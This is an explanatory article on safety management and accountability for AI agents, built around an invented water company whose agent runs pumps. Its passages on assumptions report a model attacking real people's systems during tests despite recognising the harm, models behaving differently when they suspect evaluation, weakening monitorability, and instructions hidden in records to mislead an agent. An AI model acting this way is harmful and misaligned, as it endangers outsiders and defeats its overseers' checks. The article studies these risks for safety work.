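# Safety management and accountability for AI agents in organisations

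## What is safety management, and when is an AI agent an actor in it?

Safety management is the organised work of finding out how an activity could hurt people, reducing that danger to a level society accepts, and checking that it stays there. Airlines, chemical plants, railways, hospitals and water companies all practise it, usually with oversight from a regulator. It developed around human workers and machines whose behaviour engineers could predict. Organisations now also give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools or equipment. Some agents write and release software, while others deal with customers, place orders or adjust industrial machinery.

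### Hazard, risk, control and duty holder

Safety specialists distinguish between a hazard and a risk, though the two words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator for Great Britain, wrote for its own staff, gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. Someone could slip on it. The risk is the likelihood that the water causes a fall, combined with how bad the fall would be. The same puddle carries a small risk on a back stair that one person uses and a much larger one at a hospital entrance.

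Engineers who study whole systems use "hazard" more strictly, to mean a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. A lift door open onto an empty shaft is a hazard in this sense, though it harms nobody unless someone steps through. This stricter sense suits software, which does damage indirectly, by putting other things into a dangerous state.

A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. Engineers may build it in, like an interlock that keeps the lift door shut, or staff may carry it out, like a daily inspection. Controls seldom remove a risk entirely, so somebody must have the authority to accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk. *Safer Complex Systems*, a University of York study (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), therefore defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and treats acceptability as something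 societies construct. Civil aviation sets the limit at one catastrophic event per billion flying hours. Other industries use a grid of likelihood against severity and judge which squares are tolerable.

British law makes a duty holder responsible for controlling a risk. HSE describes the duty holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk. Manufacturers have duties of their own, but an employer who buys a machine is still responsible for controlling its risks.

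### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's standing arrangements for setting safety policy, managing risk, checking that controls work and training staff. Aviation has the best-known version. *Safety Management System*, a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides an SMS into four components. A warehouse where forklift trucks and people share the floor can illustrate them.

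*Safety policy* records senior management's commitment to safety, sets objectives and states who is accountable for what. The warehouse's managing director signs a page stating that any worker may stop a truck, that no delivery target overrides this, and that the site manager is accountable for the trucks.

*Safety risk management* means describing the system, identifying the hazards, analysing and assessing the risk, and then controlling it. For example, before the storage racks are moved, the site manager walks the new layout, finds a blind corner where trucks will cross the footpath to the canteen, and reroutes the path behind a barrier.

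*Safety assurance* means continually checking whether the controls work, through audits, employee reports and data analysis. For example, a supervisor counts the near misses at that corner every month.

*Safety promotion* covers training, communication and sharing lessons. New drivers learn why the corner is dangerous, and staff discuss a near miss from another depot at the Monday briefing.

Most safety management activity moves between risk management and assurance. Once managers accept a risk, operation begins and assurance monitors it. If monitoring finds drivers ignoring the speed limit at the corner, the control may still be good, and the FAA scheme calls for corrective action to restore it. But if every driver keeps to the limit and the near misses continue, the control itself is inadequate, and the problem returns to risk management for a new analysis. The same distinction applies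 to an AI agent. An agent that breaches its limits needs correcting, but if trouble arises while it keeps to every limit, someone set the limits wrongly.

### Prescribed measures, goals and ALARP

Law can set how much control is required in two ways. A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure, such as a guard rail of a stated height on every raised platform. A goal-setting rule sets the result, such as that people should not fall from platforms, and lets the employer decide how to achieve it.

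Britain moved towards setting goals in safety law after Lord Robens's inquiry reported in 1972. According to Solicitors Journal's *Firm footing*, Robens concluded that the people in an industry were best placed to identify and control its risks, and most of the inquiry's findings went into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. But the law still prescribes specific requirements for some of the more dangerous substances and activities, and a company may begin certain kinds of work only with HSE's consent.

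One merit of goal-setting law is that it covers new technologies. HSE considers that the 1974 Act applies whatever technology an employer uses, including AI, and that any use of AI affecting health and safety at work needs a risk assessment and suitable controls. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the rules apply.

Duty holders must protect people only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which risk specialists usually call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have made an underground roadway secure. The Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and that the owner escapes the duty only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's guide gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million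 to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Let *C* be the cost of a safety measure and *B* the value of the harm it would avert, both in money. Under the ordinary rule, a company adopts the measure when *B* is greater than *C*. Under ALARP, it adopts the measure unless *C* is greater than *D* × *B*, where *D* is a disproportion factor larger than one. Suppose a sensor costs £300,000 and would avert harm worth £200,000. Under the ordinary rule, the company would not fit it. Under ALARP, the company must fit it unless a cost of one and a half times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate, which is hard to maintain if the harm is a large loss of life. No general formula exists for *D*. HSE's guide says only that the disproportion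 can be greater where the risk is greater, and that the calculation is one consideration among several.

Harm will sometimes follow even from a risk that a company has properly reduced to ALARP, which the guide calls uncomfortable but inescapable. The legal basis for ALARP is also thinner than the frequent citation of *Edwards* suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a magazine for safety practitioners, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a prosecution, and came a quarter of a century before the Act it now helps to interpret. HSE acknowledges that the courts have offered little other guidance.

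In most workplaces nobody does this calculation. The inspector compares the employer's controls with recognised good practice, which means the standards HSE has settled in discussion with employers, unions and others. An employer who departs from those standards has to show that the alternative works at least as well. A new technology may have no relevant good practice. Under the guide, inspectors then follow existing practice as far as it goes, ask what more could be done, and weigh each further measure against its cost from first principles. This is largely the situation with AI agents. HSE says it wants AI risk to stop being novel as benchmarks develop, which implies that it is still novel. For now, a company that deploys an agent has to do much more of this reasoning itself than a company that buys a forklift.

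### Where control is exercised

Whether a forklift injures someone depends on the forklift, its driver, the delivery schedule and the site manager's rules. Together they form a sociotechnical system, meaning people, organisations, rules and technology that jointly produce an outcome. *System and Actor Perspectives on Sociotechnical Systems* (de Bruijn and Herder, 2009) describes such a system as a complex physical system joined to a network of actors who depend on one another. Water supply is a standard example because it needs operators, contractors, electricity companies and regulators as well as pumps and pipes.

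The boundary of such a system is partly a matter of choice. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an automated car. An engineer interested in how it drives may treat it as a set of sensors, computers and actuators, while anyone studying a transport service has to include other road users and the city's infrastructure. Similarly, for an AI agent, a boundary drawn around the control room leaves out the company that supplies the AI model, even though that company may be able to change the agent's behaviour by updating the model.

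The York study sorts the means of control into three layers. It adapts a scheme by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, which has six levels, from government down to the work itself.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Controls set up in advance | Controls used during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Law, regulation and standards, which express how much residual risk society will accept | Standards and industry guidelines that keep pace with the technology | Using what went wrong in one system to prompt checks on others |
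| Management | Coordination of design, operation and maintenance, including across company boundaries | Risk management within the organisation and its supply chain | Analysis of operating data for early signs of danger |
| Task and technical | Design and safety analysis, and the tasks that operators and users perform | Hazard analysis and independent assessment | Emergency rehearsals; making the system's behaviour visible to its users |

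An analysis should cover all three layers because some failures arise between them. McDermid and colleagues repeatedly use the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. At the technical layer, pilots found it extremely difficult to override an automatic flight-control function. At the management layer, a congressional committee identified a culture of concealment. At the governance layer, the regulator let the aircraft keep flying after the first accident. McDermid and colleagues call this a systemic failure, meaning that it arose from interactions among the parts, including the pilots, and that someone inspecting each part alone might not have predicted it. A tyre that bursts on landing because a badly made brake has seized would not be a systemic failure, however serious the result.

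The framework is presented as a first version that can describe a system but cannot yet predict how risky one will be. It was presented at a workshop of 131 participants from 20 countries in September 2020. *Safer Complex Systems strategy*, published by Engineering X, the engineering collaboration that commissioned the York work, reports that most participants found it useful. They also wanted finer detail within the layers, more attention to behaviour and culture, and a stage before design, where later problems often start. The lack of that earlier stage seems important for AI agents, because the decision to give an agent the job comes before any design work.

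McDermid and colleagues name three sources of difficulty with AI: unpredictable surroundings, unpredictable behaviour by the system itself, and the growing transfer of decisions from people to machines. The transfer of decisions most clearly distinguishes an agent from earlier kinds of automation.

### Tool, automated controller, agent

If an operator reads a gauge and turns a dial to set the speed of a pump that fills a reservoir, the operator selects the action and the dial is a tool. A forecasting program that recommends a pump speed is also a tool, provided the operator actually decides.

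An automated controller follows choices that its designer has already made. For example, an engineer may write a rule that starts a pump when the water falls below two metres and stops it when the water reaches four. Such rules can be elaborate, and a controller may calculate a speed that nobody wrote down. But it does so from a formula that an engineer can read and test, and that determines the response in advance.

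An AI agent receives a goal, such as keeping the reservoirs adequately full at the lowest energy cost, and chooses its own actions as it works. It might slow one pump, request an inspection of another, then recheck the pressure readings and revise its plan. Nobody chose that sequence for that situation beforehand. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, similarly says that traditional software typically follows a fixed method for solving a problem, whereas agentic AI can generate different methods and, with suitable connections to other software, carry them out. Most current agents rest on a large language model, a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text. The ICO expects them to show some degree of perception, planning, action and memory.

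Whether an AI system is a tool or an agent depends more on how it is used than on the underlying model. A language model that drafts pump settings for an engineer to consider is a tool, but the same model becomes an agent if it is permitted to apply the settings. Marketing is a poor guide to the difference, and the ICO has seen the term "AI agent" applied to chatbots with no connection to any outside tool. Some cases are unclear, most obviously when a person nominally approves every action but has no time to think about any of them.

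### What safety science means by an actor

A machine that selects actions might be called an actor, and one use of the word in safety science already includes things. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes the usual division of the field's history into three ages, in which researchers looked for the causes of accidents first in technology, then in human factors, then in organisations. An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because it is technology, but it makes the kind of decisions that human-factors research has studied in people, and an organisation decides how much it may do.

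Haavik recommends actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour helped to develop, for cases where the social and the material are tightly coupled. Researchers who use the theory examine what difference each participant, human or object, makes to the others. A speed bump, for example, slows traffic that a police officer would otherwise have to slow, so an account of safety on that street that mentions only people is incomplete. In *On Components and Relations in Sociotechnical System*, Haavik goes further and argues that relations come first and shape the components. Software that sets pump speeds is harmless when connected to a simulator but critical to safety when connected to a water main, even though its code is the same. Haavik accepts that assessing relations takes more work than going through a ready-made list of components.

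For day-to-day safety management, a useful definition of an actor is anyone or anything in a system whose own choices of action affect the system's safety. "Choice" here means only selection among the available actions. Latour's definition, which includes speed bumps, is too wide for this purpose. By the narrower definition, the duty engineer and an AI agent with access to the pumps are actors, but a level switch is not. A hazard analysis therefore has to consider which actions the agent might select, as it would for a human operator, as well as how the equipment might break.

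Calling an AI agent an actor in safety management does not determine its legal or moral status. Under British law, the duty holder is a person or an organisation, and software is neither. McDermid and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had relevant control over it and understood its likely consequences. Safety managers can do their work without knowing whether a machine could ever meet these conditions. Being an actor is also separate from being accountable, which means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences.

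Haavik's own material also gives a reason to be careful with the word "actor". Haavik retells the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's study of how the "killer drunk" came to be blamed for alcohol-related road deaths. Blaming the individual driver allowed car makers and the drinks industry to disown the problem, and drew attention away from unsafe cars and from planning policies that put bars where people could reach them only by car. Blaming an AI agent could serve the same purpose. "The agent did it" may accurately describe which part of the system selected an action and still be a way to avoid asking who connected the agent to the pumps.

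### The water company

The later questions will draw on an invented example, a water company that uses an AI agent to help run its pumping stations. The agent can read sensor data on flow, pressure, reservoir levels and pump condition. It can change pump settings within a range the company permits, and does so about 200 times a day. It can also raise maintenance orders, which are requests for people to do the work. A duty engineer supervises the agent.

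The hazards are states of the network, such as water pressure too high for the pipes to bear or low enough for dirty water to seep in. The permitted range and the engineer's supervision are controls. The company remains the duty holder even when it buys the agent from a supplier. All three York layers are present: the regulators above the company, the managers who set the range and staff the control room, and the software, pumps and engineer.

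Two hundred changes a day is about one every seven minutes, or 73,000 a year. If one change in 10,000 put the network into a hazardous state, the company would have to catch about seven such events a year. The company also needs to monitor the agent's maintenance orders, even though the agent doesn't do the repairs itself. If it raises an order for the wrong pump, a crew will take a sound machine out of service, and if it fails to raise an order, a worn pump will keep running.

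## Which assumptions of safety management do AI agents break?

The water company uses familiar controls: a permitted range for the pumps and an engineer who watches them. These controls work only if certain assumptions hold, for instance that the equipment behaves much as it did last month, or that the engineer can act before a pipe bursts. Safety managers seldom write such assumptions down because they have mostly been true enough for pumps and people. A company needs to check six of them before it relies on its existing arrangements to manage an agent. Several already held poorly for human staff, so the practices that organisations developed to cope with people may also work for agents.

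### Technology varies little and people vary much

An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of similar valves. Workers are less predictable, so organisations give them procedures, training and supervisors, and have often replaced them with machines, which are more consistent.

An AI agent is technology, but it does not behave consistently. A large language model may give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Small differences in the input can also produce large differences in the output. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, says this undermines ordinary testing. If a conventional formula gives sensible pump speeds at water levels of three metres and four metres, an engineer can usually trust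 it at three and a half. Good results from a trained AI model at both levels do not guarantee a good result between them. Sensor noise might even make the agent speed up and slow down a pump while the water level is steady.

Ordinary software fails systematically. The same input triggers the same fault every time, so engineers can find and remove it. An AI model's failures are in principle systematic too, but nobody can list the inputs that trigger them, and Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random. Engineers have good methods for random hardware failures, but many of these methods rely on tracing a system failure to a failed part, which nobody can yet do inside a complex trained model.

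Treating variation among staff only as a source of mistakes was already one-sided, because staff also keep a plant running by departing from procedures that do not fit the day's conditions. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) builds on this observation. In one respect, agents vary less than people do. Duty engineers differ in their habits, but if ten pumping stations use the same model, they all have the same weakness and may all show it on the same day.

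### Harm is accidental

Safety managers mainly try to prevent errors, and leave deliberate harm to security specialists. The two professions use different methods. A safety engineer uses hazard analysis to look for ways a system could go wrong, while a security engineer may draw an attack tree, a diagram that branches from an attacker's goal into the ways of achieving it.

Habli and McDermid (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that stopping at this distinction is counterproductive. An attacker who gets into a power plant's control system can cause an industrial accident, so a hazard analysis has to include attackers. AI blurs the boundary further. Small stickers on a stop sign can make a driverless car misread it, and any resulting crash would be a safety failure with a malicious cause. Similarly, someone with access to the water company's maintenance records could hide an instruction there for the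 agent to find.

Habli and McDermid sort harm by intent into accidents and malice, but agents can do harm that fits neither category well. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, tried to attack real people's systems during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later found that in simulations the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that real people would come to harm. Such an attack is hard to call an accident, because the model could identify the harm, or malice, because the attack served a task that the testers had set.

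The nearest human equivalent is a forklift driver who switches off a speed limiter to meet a delivery target. The driver knowingly breaks the rule but means no harm. Safety specialists call this a violation rather than an error, so the assumption had already failed for people. Employers deal with violations by changing the targets that encourage them, watching for them, and disciplining staff. Better targets and closer monitoring can work for agents too, but it is not obvious what disciplining an agent would mean.

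It makes sense for the water company to start with the hazardous state, which is pressure low enough to let dirty water into a pipe. That state is equally dangerous whether the agent misread a sensor, an intruder misled the agent, or the agent correctly predicted the fall in pressure and slowed the pumps anyway to save energy. Habli and McDermid suggest that the idea of "risk" could unite the safety and security analyses.

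### Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour at work

A manufacturer tests a pump at the factory, and the customer assumes that it will perform similarly at the reservoir. A pump cannot detect where it is, but AI models increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise or suspect that someone is testing them. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

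A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently, so this figure does not by itself discredit the results. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what the model does. In its automated audits of the same model, an investigator reviewed each transcript using interpretability tools, which examine the computation inside a model, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour.

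A safety manager needs an estimate of how much more often agents break their limits at work than in tests. If a company knew that they did so twice as often, it could double the rate it measured. Without such an estimate it cannot correct the test result, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Bad results are still informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take undesired behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

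It may also be dangerous for an agent to mistake real work for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during tests whose instructions wrongly described the setting as a simulation. An agent at the water company might be similarly careless if it took its job for an exercise.

People also behave differently when they are observed. Learners keep to the speed limit on a driving test, and factories tidy up before an announced inspection, so regulators make unannounced visits and study operating records. Records of real work are probably better evidence than tests or announced inspections for agents too, but they are not enough on their own. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors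 catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Duplicate checks fail independently

Hospitals have two nurses check a dangerous drug, and aircraft carry duplicate instruments. If each check misses one fault in 100 and the two are independent, both miss only one fault in 10,000. Engineers have long known that backups may not be independent. Two pumps that share a power supply will both stop if it fails, and a second nurse who trusts the first may hardly look.

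For an AI agent, the second check is often another AI model. AISI says that one frontier agent typically monitors another, and Adelard expects that some AI behaviour may be too complex for conventional systems to monitor effectively. A company that uses one model to check another needs to know whether both make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on three datasets. They compared the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions from another, and the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description. For each pair of models on a leaderboard, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers would not count as shared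 error.

In the set with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would match a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they matched 60% of the time. In the set with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that buying two highly accurate models from different suppliers will not eliminate shared errors.

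Suppose a company has two models answer separately and investigates whenever they disagree. A mistake goes undetected only if both models give the same wrong answer. The share of answers that are undetected mistakes is therefore *p* × *q* × *a*, where *p* is how often the first model is wrong, *q* is how often the second is wrong when the first is, and *a* is how often their answers match when both are wrong. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time.

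- If the errors are independent and each question has three wrong answers, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3%.
- If *a* is 60%, as in the smaller set of models, the result is 0.6%.
- If the models also tend to fail on the same questions, *q* rises. With an invented value of 50%, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, which is nine times the independent estimate.

Adding more models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote misses the right answer when only a minority of models choose it.

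These percentages come from legal and general-knowledge questions, so they do not apply directly to the water company's pump settings. A second model would still catch some of the agent's mistakes, but the company cannot justify multiplying the two error rates to estimate how often both would be wrong. A mechanical valve that opens when pressure gets too high is a more independent check, because it works without training data and cannot have learned the same errors as the agent.

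### The approved system stays the same between reviews

Annual audits and certificates make sense because most changes are slow or somebody announces them. An inspector who approves a pressure vessel in March can expect it to be only slightly more worn in September. Conventional software also fits this pattern, since it stays the same until someone installs a new version, and its developers can often show that an update left the other parts unchanged.

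Developers of AI systems cannot show this. Adelard points out that test results apply only to the version tested. Changing the model or its training data alters its behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, even in areas that seem unrelated to the change, so a company should expect that correcting one error will introduce others. If the water company's supplier replaces the model overnight, the company's test results no longer apply to the agent, even though its name and permitted range are unchanged.

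Performance can also decline without an update. A trained model usually does best in the conditions that were most common in its training data. When conditions shift, which is called data drift, the model may become less accurate even though every reading stays within the approved limits. For example, a flow sensor might slowly lose accuracy, or a new housing estate might change the morning peak in demand. Adelard therefore wants the approved operating conditions to cover how often different inputs occur as well as their range. The duty engineer may be slow to notice the decline, because months of good performance have built up trust.

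People also change between reviews. They tire, learn shortcuts and change jobs, so employers run refresher courses and handovers. But a workforce changes one person at a time, and colleagues often notice when someone's work slips. By contrast, a supplier can replace the model at all of a company's pumping stations in one night. The company can reduce this danger by requiring a fixed version in its contract, though even a fixed version has to work in changing conditions.

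### A person has time to intervene

Many controls rely on a person to step in when an alarm sounds, such as a duty engineer who checks the screen and takes over. This works only if the person can notice, understand and fix the problem before someone gets hurt. Adelard similarly holds that supervision is effective only when the operator can identify the need to intervene and then bring the system to a safe state.

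Whether the water company meets this condition depends on the hazard. A reservoir may take hours to run low, but a pump that stops abruptly can send a damaging pressure wave along a main within seconds, before anyone has read the alarm.

Checking every change would also be a heavy workload. Checking each of the agent's 200 daily changes for two minutes would take the engineers on duty six hours and forty minutes a day, nearly all of it spent confirming that nothing was wrong. Such work makes people less attentive. Habli and McDermid recall the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The car's software misclassified Herzberg, and by the time it predicted a crash it could no longer avoid one. US investigators named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The design of the operator's job and Uber's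 safety culture had increased the risk of "automation complacency", or relying too much on the machine. So this assumption had failed before companies began using agents.

Agents make it harder to understand what is happening. Adelard observes that an AI system may reach a good result by an unusual route whose first steps look like a failure. An agent that lets a reservoir's level fall in the evening may be making room for cheaper pumping overnight, or it may have misread a sensor. An engineer who steps in at once may spoil a good plan, but waiting to find out leaves less time to recover if something is wrong.

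The breadth of the agent's authority also affects how early anyone can step in. Adelard distinguishes limited control, such as adjusting one setting up to a fixed limit, from full autonomy, in which a system plans sequences of actions across several connected systems. Probably nobody can list every sequence a fully autonomous system might choose, so its monitors can react to an unsafe state but cannot reliably prevent one. The water company's agent adjusts many pumps and also raises maintenance orders. Although its control looks limited, two permitted actions, such as slowing one pump and sending a crew to dismantle another, could together leave a district without pressure.

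### Epistemic accidents

A company may examine all these assumptions carefully and still have an accident because something everyone had good reason to believe turns out to be false. The sociologist John Downer calls this an epistemic accident. He introduced the category in *Anatomy of a disaster* (2010) to challenge the idea that every failure implies an error somebody could have foreseen.

The standard example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 whose fuselage failed in mid-air over Hawaii in 1988. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) explains that the designers had misunderstood how aluminium weakens under a particular combination of manufacturing flaws, rivet layout and salty air. They had never experimented with that combination, and the safety tests did not reveal the mistake because they left out the same conditions.

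Diligence cannot remove this problem entirely. A safety test has to reproduce every feature of the world that could affect the result, but there are potentially infinitely many and testers can control only a few. They choose which to include using a theory about which ones matter, and the test cannot check that theory. Downer argues that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident was at least partly of this kind. The flood defences performed as designed, but the design relied on a mistaken belief about how large an earthquake, and therefore a tsunami, could be. The regulators' models relied on the same belief, so checking the design against them could not reveal the mistake.

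Downer contrasts these accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several small, familiar failures combine in a way too improbable to predict. An epistemic accident can come from a single false belief, and once investigators have found that belief, engineers can prevent a repetition. This helps in aviation, where a design may fly for decades and a lesson about its rivets stays true. It helps less with AI agents, because a lesson about one model may not apply to its replacement.

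The idea is open to abuse because companies have an incentive to describe their accidents as unforeseeable. Downer concedes that Fukushima is a weaker example if operators have a duty to reassess their plants as the science changes. The same reasoning applies to agents. Researchers have now published evidence of evaluation awareness and of shared errors between models, so a company that relied entirely on good test results and a second model would struggle to argue that its confidence was reasonable.

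### Outright failures and weakened assumptions

An assumption fails outright if relying on it leads a manager to look for danger in the wrong place. It is only weakened if the practice that depends on it still provides protection, but less than before.

By this test, the assumption that technology varies little fails outright for the agent, though it still holds for the pumps. The assumption that harm is accidental also fails outright, and safety specialists had begun to give it up before agents arrived. The assumption that an approved system stays the same fails outright if a supplier can change the model without the company's agreement. If the version is fixed, the assumption is only weakened, because conditions still change. Whether or not these failures call for a new paradigm, a company cannot fix them with more of the same checks.

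AI agents weaken the other three assumptions. Tests can still reveal that an agent is unsafe, but they provide weaker evidence that it is safe. A second model will catch some of the first model's mistakes, but fewer than multiplying the two models' error rates would suggest. An engineer has time to respond to a slowly emptying reservoir but not to a pressure wave, so the company has to decide for each hazard whether human intervention counts as a control.

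## Who is accountable for what an AI agent does?

If a pressure wave bursts a main before the duty engineer can read the alarm, the engineer's supervision was never a control for that hazard. Investigators may still begin by asking what the engineer was doing. Whether the engineer deserves blame, and who else should answer for the burst, depends partly on what "responsible" means. People use the word in several senses, and some disputes about AI arise because each side means something different by it.

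### Four kinds of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four kinds, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of something. On one suggested test, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. A dropped match, dry grass and wind may all be causes of the same fire. Storms and software can be causes too, and being a cause does not imply blame.

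*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. An AI agent can have tasks, but only people and organisations can have legal or moral duties. A role can also be unsuitable for the person given it. Porter and colleagues ask whether the role is clear, suits the setting, can be performed with the support available, and is compatible with the person's other duties. For example, people cannot take control of a driverless car instantly, so a role that requires them to do so is unsuitable.

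*Legal liability* means that a person or organisation can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, but many regulatory offences require only the act. To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm.

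A person is *morally responsible* for an outcome only if they caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise (the control condition), and could have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition). They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care.

Causing harm is not enough for legal liability or moral responsibility, though it is always necessary for moral responsibility and usually necessary for liability. The main exception is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work. This rule does not fit AI agents well, because software cannot commit a legal wrong for which the employer could be liable. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company or a person who works for it was at fault.

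### One bad pump setting

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses these distinctions to draw diagrams of who is responsible for what. A team lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved, what each has to do, and what each relies on, such as a warning or a dataset. The team then joins them with labelled lines. A line might show that an engineer has the task of answering an alarm, or that one organisation is subordinate to another. After an accident, the team adds lines for causes, liability and blame.

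Suppose the water company's agent slows the pump that feeds a hilltop district at three in the morning to save energy. The new speed is within the permitted range. But the district's pressure sensor is stuck on the previous evening's healthy reading, and a repair crew has closed the district's other supply main. A separate alarm sounds after ten minutes, while the only engineer on duty is dealing with a burst pipe across town. The engineer raises the pump speed after 40 minutes. By then dirty water has seeped in through a cracked pipe, and 30 people fall ill.

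Investigators learn that the AI model's developer knew the model sometimes relies on frozen readings. The developer had warned the integrator, the firm that connected the model to the pumps. The integrator did not pass on the warning, and its software did not flag readings that had stopped changing. The manager who approved the permitted range had assumed that both mains would be open.

| Actor | Causal contribution | Role | Possible legal liability | Control and knowledge |
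|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplied a model that sometimes trusts frozen readings | Test the model and disclose known weaknesses | Contract with the integrator; perhaps negligence | Knew of the weakness and disclosed it; had no say over the pumps |
| Integrator | Left frozen readings unflagged and kept the warning to itself | Fit the model to the water network; pass on warnings | Contract with the water company; negligence | Knew of the weakness and could have fixed the software |
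| Water company | Gave the agent access to the pumps; put one engineer on the night shift | Duty holder for the safety of the supply | Prosecution; claims from the people who fell ill | Chose the staffing; could foresee that a sensor would fail one day |
| Approving manager | Set a lower limit that was unsafe with one main closed | Check the range against the conditions the network will meet | Personal prosecution, if senior enough and neglectful | Could have set a higher limit or asked about closures |
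| Duty engineer | Raised the pump speed too late | Supervise the agent and answer alarms | Breach of an employee's duty to take reasonable care | Had two emergencies at once; did not know about the sensor |

Every actor in the table was a cause, including the agent. The agent also had a task, but its last two columns could not be filled in. The engineer's delay came last and is the easiest to see, but the moral case against the engineer is the weakest of the five. The integrator's position looks worst because it had the warning and could have acted on it.

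The law would put most of the burden on the water company. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone meant harm, and the company has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. The people who fell ill would probably sue the company too, rather than try to establish what happened inside the model. Porter and colleagues expect something similar in their own hypothetical case, a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. They say a claimant may prefer to pursue whoever built or maintained the crewless ship's salt-covered cameras, because tracing the failure of its collision-avoidance software to a person or company could be extremely complicated. The water company could then try to recover its losses from the integrator, but whether it succeeded would depend on their contract.

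Small changes to the facts would change how accountability is divided. If the engineer had muted the alarm to sleep, the engineer would deserve much more of the blame. If the engineer had twice asked for a second person on nights and the manager had refused, the manager would have had the knowledge and the power to prevent the delay. If the integrator had passed on the warning and the company had filed it unread, much of the integrator's share of the blame would move to the company.

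A company gains more from drawing the map before anything goes wrong. Ryan and colleagues have the team check each task against a list of prompts, a technique borrowed from hazard studies in industries such as chemicals. With the prompt "missing", the team might find that nobody has the job of telling the manager when a crew closes a main. "Overloaded" applies to the lone night engineer, and "late" to an alarm that takes ten minutes to sound. The company can fix all of these cheaply.

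The method is new, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can document every decision that contributes to a complex system and that judgements about who deserves blame may be highly subjective. Two teams could draw different maps of the same incident, but they would at least be able to identify which line they disagreed about.

### The responsibility gap

Blame is fairly easy to assign in the pump example because several people did their jobs badly. Suppose instead that the integrator's software flagged frozen readings, the manager allowed for closed mains, and two engineers were on duty, but the agent still found a harmful combination of permitted settings that no test had revealed. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, describes this problem. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because that person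 can control and predict it. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither of them can predict or control. Blaming them would then be unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

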